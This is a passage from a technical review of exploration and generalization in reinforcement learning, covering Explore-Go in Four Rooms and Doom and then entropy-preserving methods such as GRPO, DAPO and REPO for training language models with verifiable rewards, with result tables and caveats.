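The proposed remedy is a method called Explore-Go. At the start of each training episode, a separate exploration policy that ignores the task's reward chooses the actions for a random number of steps between 0 and a maximum $K$. The main agent then takes over and treats its current state as the start of the episode. It trains only on what happens from that point, so it learns the consequences of its own choices from many different starting states, which makes its value estimates for those states more accurate. At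 test time, the main agent acts from the first step.

Explore-Go also works with PPO, which needs experience from its current policy. Explore-Go changes only the starting states, so everything PPO learns from still comes from that policy. EDE can't be used with PPO because it learns from actions that differ from the ones it would choose when acting for reward.

In Four Rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 contexts and tested them on 200 unreachable ones, all with new doorways. They used 20 seeds and counted the exploratory steps towards the total of 8 million. Explore-Go improved test performance for both the deep Q-network and PPO, although PPO did worse on the training contexts. These results appear only in graphs. The PPO result bears on the question that EDE left open, because better training can't explain PPO's higher test score when its training score fell.

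The main comparison is with TEE, the part of EDE that gives each actor a different bonus, here based on counts. The TEE agents explored a larger share of the possible states and actions than the Explore-Go agents, but had larger value errors and scored lower on unreachable contexts. Raising the exploration coefficient of an ordinary deep Q-network from 0.01 to 0.5 had similar results. When Weltevrede and colleagues let the Explore-Go agent also train on its exploratory steps, its value errors grew and its test scores fell.

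These results suggest, but don't prove, that accuracy matters as well as coverage, because the methods differ both in which states they train on and in how accurate their values are. Weltevrede and colleagues say they haven't fully isolated the trade-off. They also didn't test Explore-Go on Procgen or compare it with the full EDE.

Explore-Go was also tested in a first-person labyrinth from the game Doom, where the object to find was in one of four places during training and one of 14 at test time. Over 20 seeds, Explore-Go hardly changed training performance but clearly improved test performance. On two simulated robot tasks, the results depended on the agent's input. When the agent received a short list of joint positions and similar numbers, Explore-Go's advantage over soft actor-critic was slight and might have been due to chance. When it received images, Explore-Go clearly helped on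 one of the two tasks, even though the baseline already used randomly cropped images. This fits the data-augmentation account, since an image contains many more irrelevant details that can happen to match the right action.

Explore-Go varies where episodes start without making the main agent more random, so its success in Four Rooms makes wider experience a more plausible explanation of the CoinRun results. But although starting in more places gives the agent more to memorize in each level, memorizing is still possible, as Zhang and colleagues showed with mazes.

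### When exploring more shouldn't help

Extra exploration in training can't help with an unreachable context that has nothing useful in common with the training contexts. Suppose every level has a door with a random four-digit code, and nothing on the screen hints at the code. An agent could try all 10,000 codes in each of 200 training levels and still know nothing about the code in a new level. It would have to explore at test time to find it.

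Theoretical work makes the same point more generally. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that for some families of contextual MDPs, no method can find the best policy for each new environment without further experience in it, so the paper aims for good average performance across environments. In the final version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues assume that one policy is close to optimal in every environment in the family. They add that different environments may need different strategies for generalization.

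If a designer knows how the contexts are related, the agent may not need to explore as much. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) deals with rewards and dynamics that change smoothly with a known quantity, such as an object's mass. It uses a linear approximation to turn experience from one context into artificial experience from nearby ones. For example, if a push gives a 1 kg cart a speed of 2 metres per second, the approximation predicts 1.8 for a 1.1 kg cart, close to the true value of 1.82. For a 2 kg cart, it predicts 0, when the true value is 1. The method can supply data from nearby contexts that exploration could never reach, but it can't supply a new maze, because walls don't change smoothly.

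It also matters whether the physics of a task has changed or only its appearance. *Before We Adapt* (2026) varies the two separately to find out what limits the reuse of world models, which learn to predict what an environment will do next. Studies of exploration could use the same approach. A new layout in Four Rooms changes both the picture and where the agent can move, so the results there don't show which change exploration helps the agent handle.

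More exploration can also make an agent worse if it leaves too few steps for learning the task. In Four Rooms, Explore-Go spent up to 50 steps exploring at the start of each episode, or 25 on average. If the agent then needed 15 steps to reach the goal, it would train on only 15 of every 40 steps. Weltevrede and colleagues found that performance didn't depend much on the exact maximum, but got worse when the maximum was very small or very large. With a small maximum the starting states hardly vary, and with a large one the agent gets little practice at the task.

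EDE also needs more computation. With five heads, each update takes about 2.5 times as long as with QR-DQN, although three heads seemed to work about as well in a small test. QR-DQN could therefore train for about 2.5 times as many steps in the same processor time, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how the two methods compare on that basis.

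## Language models: whether preserved entropy carries over to new tasks

Language models trained with reinforcement learning usually lose action entropy so fast that they nearly stop exploring early in training. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent this, but they mostly test models on the same kind of problem the models trained on, which doesn't show whether preserved entropy helps with new tasks.

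The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a problem, such as a competition mathematics question, and a program checks the final result. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) describe this as an MDP. The state is the problem and the text written so far. An action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which the environment adds to the text.

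Action entropy is then the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, and researchers usually report its average over all tokens. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows a maximum of $\ln 150{,}000\approx 11.9$, but real values are far lower because at most positions only a few tokens are likely. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at about 0.37, equivalent to choosing among 1.4 equally likely tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that entropy is higher where a model plans its next step than where it carries one out.

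Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of PPO without a value network. The model writes several answers to each problem, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, every token in the correct answers gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in the others gets −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

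### Why entropy falls early

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers 11 models from four families. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

Petrenko and colleagues explain the fall with a formula for the change in entropy after one small update. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable score for each token in each state. For a learning rate $\eta$ and advantages $A(a)$,

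$$\Delta\mathcal{H}\approx-\eta\sum_a\pi(a)^2\,\big(\ln\pi(a)+\mathcal{H}\big)\,A(a).$$

The middle factor is positive for tokens that are more likely than usual in that state and negative for unlikely ones. Entropy therefore falls when the likely tokens also have positive advantages.

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so that its entropy is 0.80. Exactly one token is correct. With a learning rate of 1, one update has these effects:

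| Correct token | New probabilities | Entropy change, formula | Entropy change, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 70% token | 76%, 15%, 8% | −0.099 | −0.102 |
| The 20% token | 65%, 25%, 10% | +0.066 | +0.062 |
| The 10% token | 68%, 20%, 11% | +0.032 | +0.032 |

A pretrained model often favours the correct token already, so the first row is the common case. In the other two rows, entropy rises at first but would fall again once the correct token became the most likely one. Falling entropy is therefore a normal part of learning, but it becomes a problem when the model settles on one approach before it has tried better ones.

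Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested a related formula in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that predicts the change in entropy from measured changes in a network's output scores. It predicted the direction correctly in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

GRPO speeds up the fall in entropy by making several updates from the same batch of answers. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Clipping also affects entropy, because it limits how much training rewards a change in a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, there is no further reward for raising a token from 1% to above 1.2% in one round, while a token at 70% can rise to 84%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the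 upper limit raises entropy and removing the lower one reduces it.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that clipping at 20% keeps the new entropy between 80% and 120% of the old, but they assume that every token's probability stays within the limits, which clipping doesn't ensure.

They also found that rounding can contribute to the collapse. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which made tokens reach the upper clipping limit more often and the lower one less often. When they removed this rounding and switched training to a more precise number format, entropy rose in a run where it had collapsed before. The average bias in their proof is only about 0.008% for a token with a probability of 0.1%, so rounding probably isn't the full explanation. But the experiment suggests that some reported collapses came partly from the software.

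### Why a plain bonus can fail

A large vocabulary makes it risky to use the obvious remedy, the entropy bonus from ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose one token gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. With an entropy coefficient of 0.1, the softmax policy chooses the right token 99.9% of the time if there are 15 tokens, but only 13% of the time if there are 150,000. In the larger vocabulary, each wrong token is very unlikely, but together they have most of the probability.

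*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a long answer gives these errors more chances to occur. If the bonus moves a probability of $\epsilon$ to unsuitable tokens at every step, an answer of $T$ tokens avoids them all with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. For $\epsilon=0.001$, this is 60% for 512 tokens but under 2% for 4,096. The formula assumes that every such token ruins the answer, which is too pessimistic when a model can notice and correct a mistake.

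Their experiments still show the expected pattern. They used PPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Entropy bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 helped when answers had to be short. On MATH, every coefficient they tried hurt once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown with a limit of 512 tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, nearly all of the accuracy the model reached without a bonus.

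The right coefficient is also hard to find. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that 0.001 was safe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while 0.005 made entropy explode. An adaptive coefficient avoids much of this difficulty. Jin and colleagues tested one that adjusts to keep entropy near a target, much like SAC's automatic tuning. It kept entropy at 0.31, and the model averaged 45.4% accuracy on mathematics, against 45.0% for GRPO. A plain entropy bonus can therefore work over a large vocabulary if its size is controlled.

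### Other ways to keep entropy up

One alternative limits the entropy bonus to plausible tokens. Huang and colleagues apply it only to the two most likely tokens, or to the smallest set with a combined probability of 99%. They report better results than with PPO alone or PPO with an ordinary bonus. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also computes entropy over a smaller set of tokens that depends on the context.

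Changing the clipping limits is simpler. A method called DAPO raises the upper limit from 20% to 28%, so unlikely tokens with positive advantages can gain probability faster. Entropy can then rise too high, because nothing brings it back down. Petrenko and colleagues therefore propose ADAPO, which adjusts the upper limit between 20% and 32% depending on whether entropy is above or below its starting value.

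Other methods limit updates on the tokens that contribute most to entropy collapse, those with both high probability and high advantage. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. According to the *Recipe* documentation for verl, a training library, these methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter model. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead reweights tokens by their estimated effect on entropy.

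Careful selection of tokens may matter less than these designs suggest. Jin and colleagues left a small, random share of the tokens with positive advantages out of the updates. Average accuracy on mathematics was 44.9%, against 45.0% for Clip-Cov, although Clip-Cov did better when the model had many attempts. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs with Clip-Cov, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as answers reached the length limit without giving a final result.

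Petrenko and colleagues' other proposal, REPO, changes the advantages. Its basic form subtracts an amount that grows with a token's log-probability, which they prove is equivalent to an entropy bonus. This form needs only the probability of the sampled token, which saves memory. They mostly tested a variant called REPO-R, which multiplies a positive advantage by $1-\zeta\ln\pi(a)$ and a negative one by $1+\zeta\ln\pi(a)$. With $\zeta=0.05$, a correct token with a probability of 1% gets 23% more credit, and a wrong one gets 23% less blame. The value of $\zeta$ doubles or halves after each round to keep entropy near its starting level.

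### Results on the training task

Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. They used 90 training tasks and two test sets, Normal and Challenge. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs. RLOO is similar to GRPO but makes only one update per batch.

| Method | 8B, Normal | 8B, Challenge | 32B, Normal | 32B, Challenge | 32B, entropy change |
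|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46 | 21 | 67 | 46 | −57% |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | 48 | 26 | 71 | 49 | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49 | 25 | 73 | 54 | +7% |
| DAPO | 51 | 28 | 73 | 52 | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53 | 30 | 78 | 58 | +102% |
| RLOO | 53 | 32 | 77 | 61 | −36% |

All the methods that preserve entropy did better than GRPO. But the adaptive bonus was about as good as REPO-R on the smaller model, and the amount of entropy doesn't explain the ranking. On the larger model, RLOO lost more than a third of its entropy and did best on the Challenge set, while DAPO, whose entropy roughly quadrupled, did worse.

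Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training matters more than its final value. As evidence, they show that test accuracy rises with the total entropy a model has accumulated by each checkpoint. That total can only grow as training continues, and accuracy usually rises too, so some of the correlation would appear even if entropy had no effect.

On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the methods' scores were much closer. The larger model solved 51% of the 2024 problems and 36% of the 2025 problems when trained with GRPO, compared with 49% and 35% with REPO-R. Entropy hadn't collapsed in those GRPO runs, so there was little for REPO-R to correct. The starting model also matters. On AppWorld with the older Qwen 2.5, a close relative of GRPO preserved entropy while RLOO lost it, but their scores were similar.

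### One attempt and 64 attempts

A model's accuracy on its first attempt and its chance of success within many attempts can change very differently. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% both on the first attempt and within 64 attempts. A model that solves every problem 10% of the time scores 10% on the first attempt but 99.9% within 64.

The model makes each of the 64 attempts with no record of the others, so it needs randomness for the same reason as the memoryless agent in the guessing game. The extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer.

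Yu and colleagues compared several training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, with one run each. They measured accuracy using the most likely tokens, success within 64 sampled attempts, and how much of the untrained model's variety of correct strategies remained. EP-GRPO and GTPO are two other variants of GRPO:

| Training | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | Variety of strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
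| None | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Training about doubled first-attempt accuracy, but no trained model solved more problems within 64 attempts than the untrained one. GTPO's entropy fell almost to zero early in training. Its first-attempt accuracy was still close to GRPO's, but its success over many attempts declined.

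Training methods that kept more strategies also tended to do better within 64 attempts, although this comparison covers only five trained models of this size. Average entropy is a poor measure of the variety of strategies. It rises when a model can use several strategies, but also when it can phrase one strategy in several ways or is uncertain while producing a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong answers than in correct ones for all 12 models they compared.

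### Tasks absent from training

If a language model is trained on mathematics and becomes more accurate on new mathematics problems, it has generalized within one domain. To provide evidence of transfer to other domains, a study has to test the model on a different kind of task without training it further. The robustness theorems don't predict the result of such a test, just as they don't predict performance on new CoinRun levels.

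Jin and colleagues ran this test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on mathematics, then tested it on programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and on following precise instructions (IF-Eval). The "one attempt" columns give the average accuracy over 64 sampled answers, and the scores for new domains are averages of the two tests:

| Training | Final entropy | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, 64 attempts | New domains, one attempt | New domains, 64 attempts |
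|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 55.3 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 18.6 | 49.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 19.5 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 19.2 | 51.6 |

Preserving entropy didn't improve transfer. Ordinary GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed, had the best single-attempt average on new domains, even counting the variants that the table leaves out. The untrained model did best there when allowed 64 attempts. On mathematics, though, all four methods that preserved entropy beat GRPO within 64 attempts.

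The average combines different results from the two new domains. On programming, GRPO scored 12.4% on a single attempt, compared with 6.3% for the adaptive bonus and 5.9% for the higher clipping limit. On instruction following, GRPO scored 29.8% and the higher limit 31.4%. Across the training variants, higher entropy was associated with much lower single-attempt scores on programming and somewhat higher ones on instruction following. The untrained model's lead when allowed 64 attempts comes entirely from instruction following, where it reached 80.5%, compared with 72.9% for the best trained model.

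High entropy may hurt programming performance because one badly chosen token can break a program. If so, the higher-entropy models might be just as capable of programming but make more random errors when sampling. Researchers could check this by also scoring each model when it always picks the most likely token. The published scores don't include a measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

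More encouragingly for preserved entropy, Jin and colleagues found that training lowered entropy less on prompts from other domains than on mathematics, so some of the remaining randomness is in areas where the model has had less practice. But GRPO also made the model more confident in both its correct and incorrect answers, and narrowed the gap in confidence between the two. A positive entropy bonus reduced this overconfidence. Better-calibrated probabilities could help a model judge when it is unsure, but they didn't improve average transfer in these tests.

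Petrenko and colleagues instead tested whether preserving entropy helps a model learn a new task. They trained Qwen-3-8B on AIME and then on AppWorld, or in the reverse order, with three runs per method. In both orders, models trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage, while those trained with DAPO and especially REPO-R kept exploring and learned more. This supports preserving entropy in a model that will be trained further, but it doesn't show that the model handles an unfamiliar task better before that training.

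The comparison has another weakness if each method was used in both stages, as the description suggests. GRPO also did worse than the others when it trained on AppWorld from the start, so its poor second-stage result may come partly from how GRPO learns on AppWorld rather than from the entropy lost in the first stage. Training all the first-stage models with the same method in the second stage would separate these effects.

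### Exploring within one answer

A language model can also explore without relying on randomness between attempts, because its earlier attempts are in its context window, the text it can take into account. Suppose the goal in a Countdown problem is to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7. The model might write that $5\times7-3$ is 32, then that $3\times5+7$ is 22, and then that $3\times7+5$ is 26. It can rule out each failure and choose the next attempt deterministically, like the agent that eliminates labels in the guessing game.

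This requires the model to recognize its own failures, since the program that checks the answer returns a result only at the end. The model also has to learn to keep searching. As in the guessing game, it rarely practises this if it solves nearly all its training problems directly.

Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP offers one way to model a language model's uncertainty about which method will work on a new problem. In Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, an agent starts with probabilities for several possible environments and updates them as it acts, so it can choose an action partly for what the result will reveal. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies this approach to language-model reasoning and cites the epistemic POMDP work. On a math problem, such a model would try a promising method, treat a contradiction as evidence against it and switch to another. The benefit comes from using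 that evidence, so average token entropy wouldn't measure it.

*e3* (2025) tests whether a model that has learned to explore can still do so when its reasoning runs longer than it did in training. Its training recipe teaches a model to search through several lines of reasoning within one answer. The paper reports that these models perform well at the length used in training and continue to perform well when allowed to write more.

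Solving more problems by reasoning for longer is different from solving a new kind of problem. *e3* predicts that exploration within an answer will also help on unfamiliar problems. This is plausible, because checking a result and trying another approach are useful in many domains, but no published experiment seems to have tested it directly. A direct test would train two models to equal accuracy on mathematics, with only one trained to explore within its answers, and then compare them on programming or another domain without further training.
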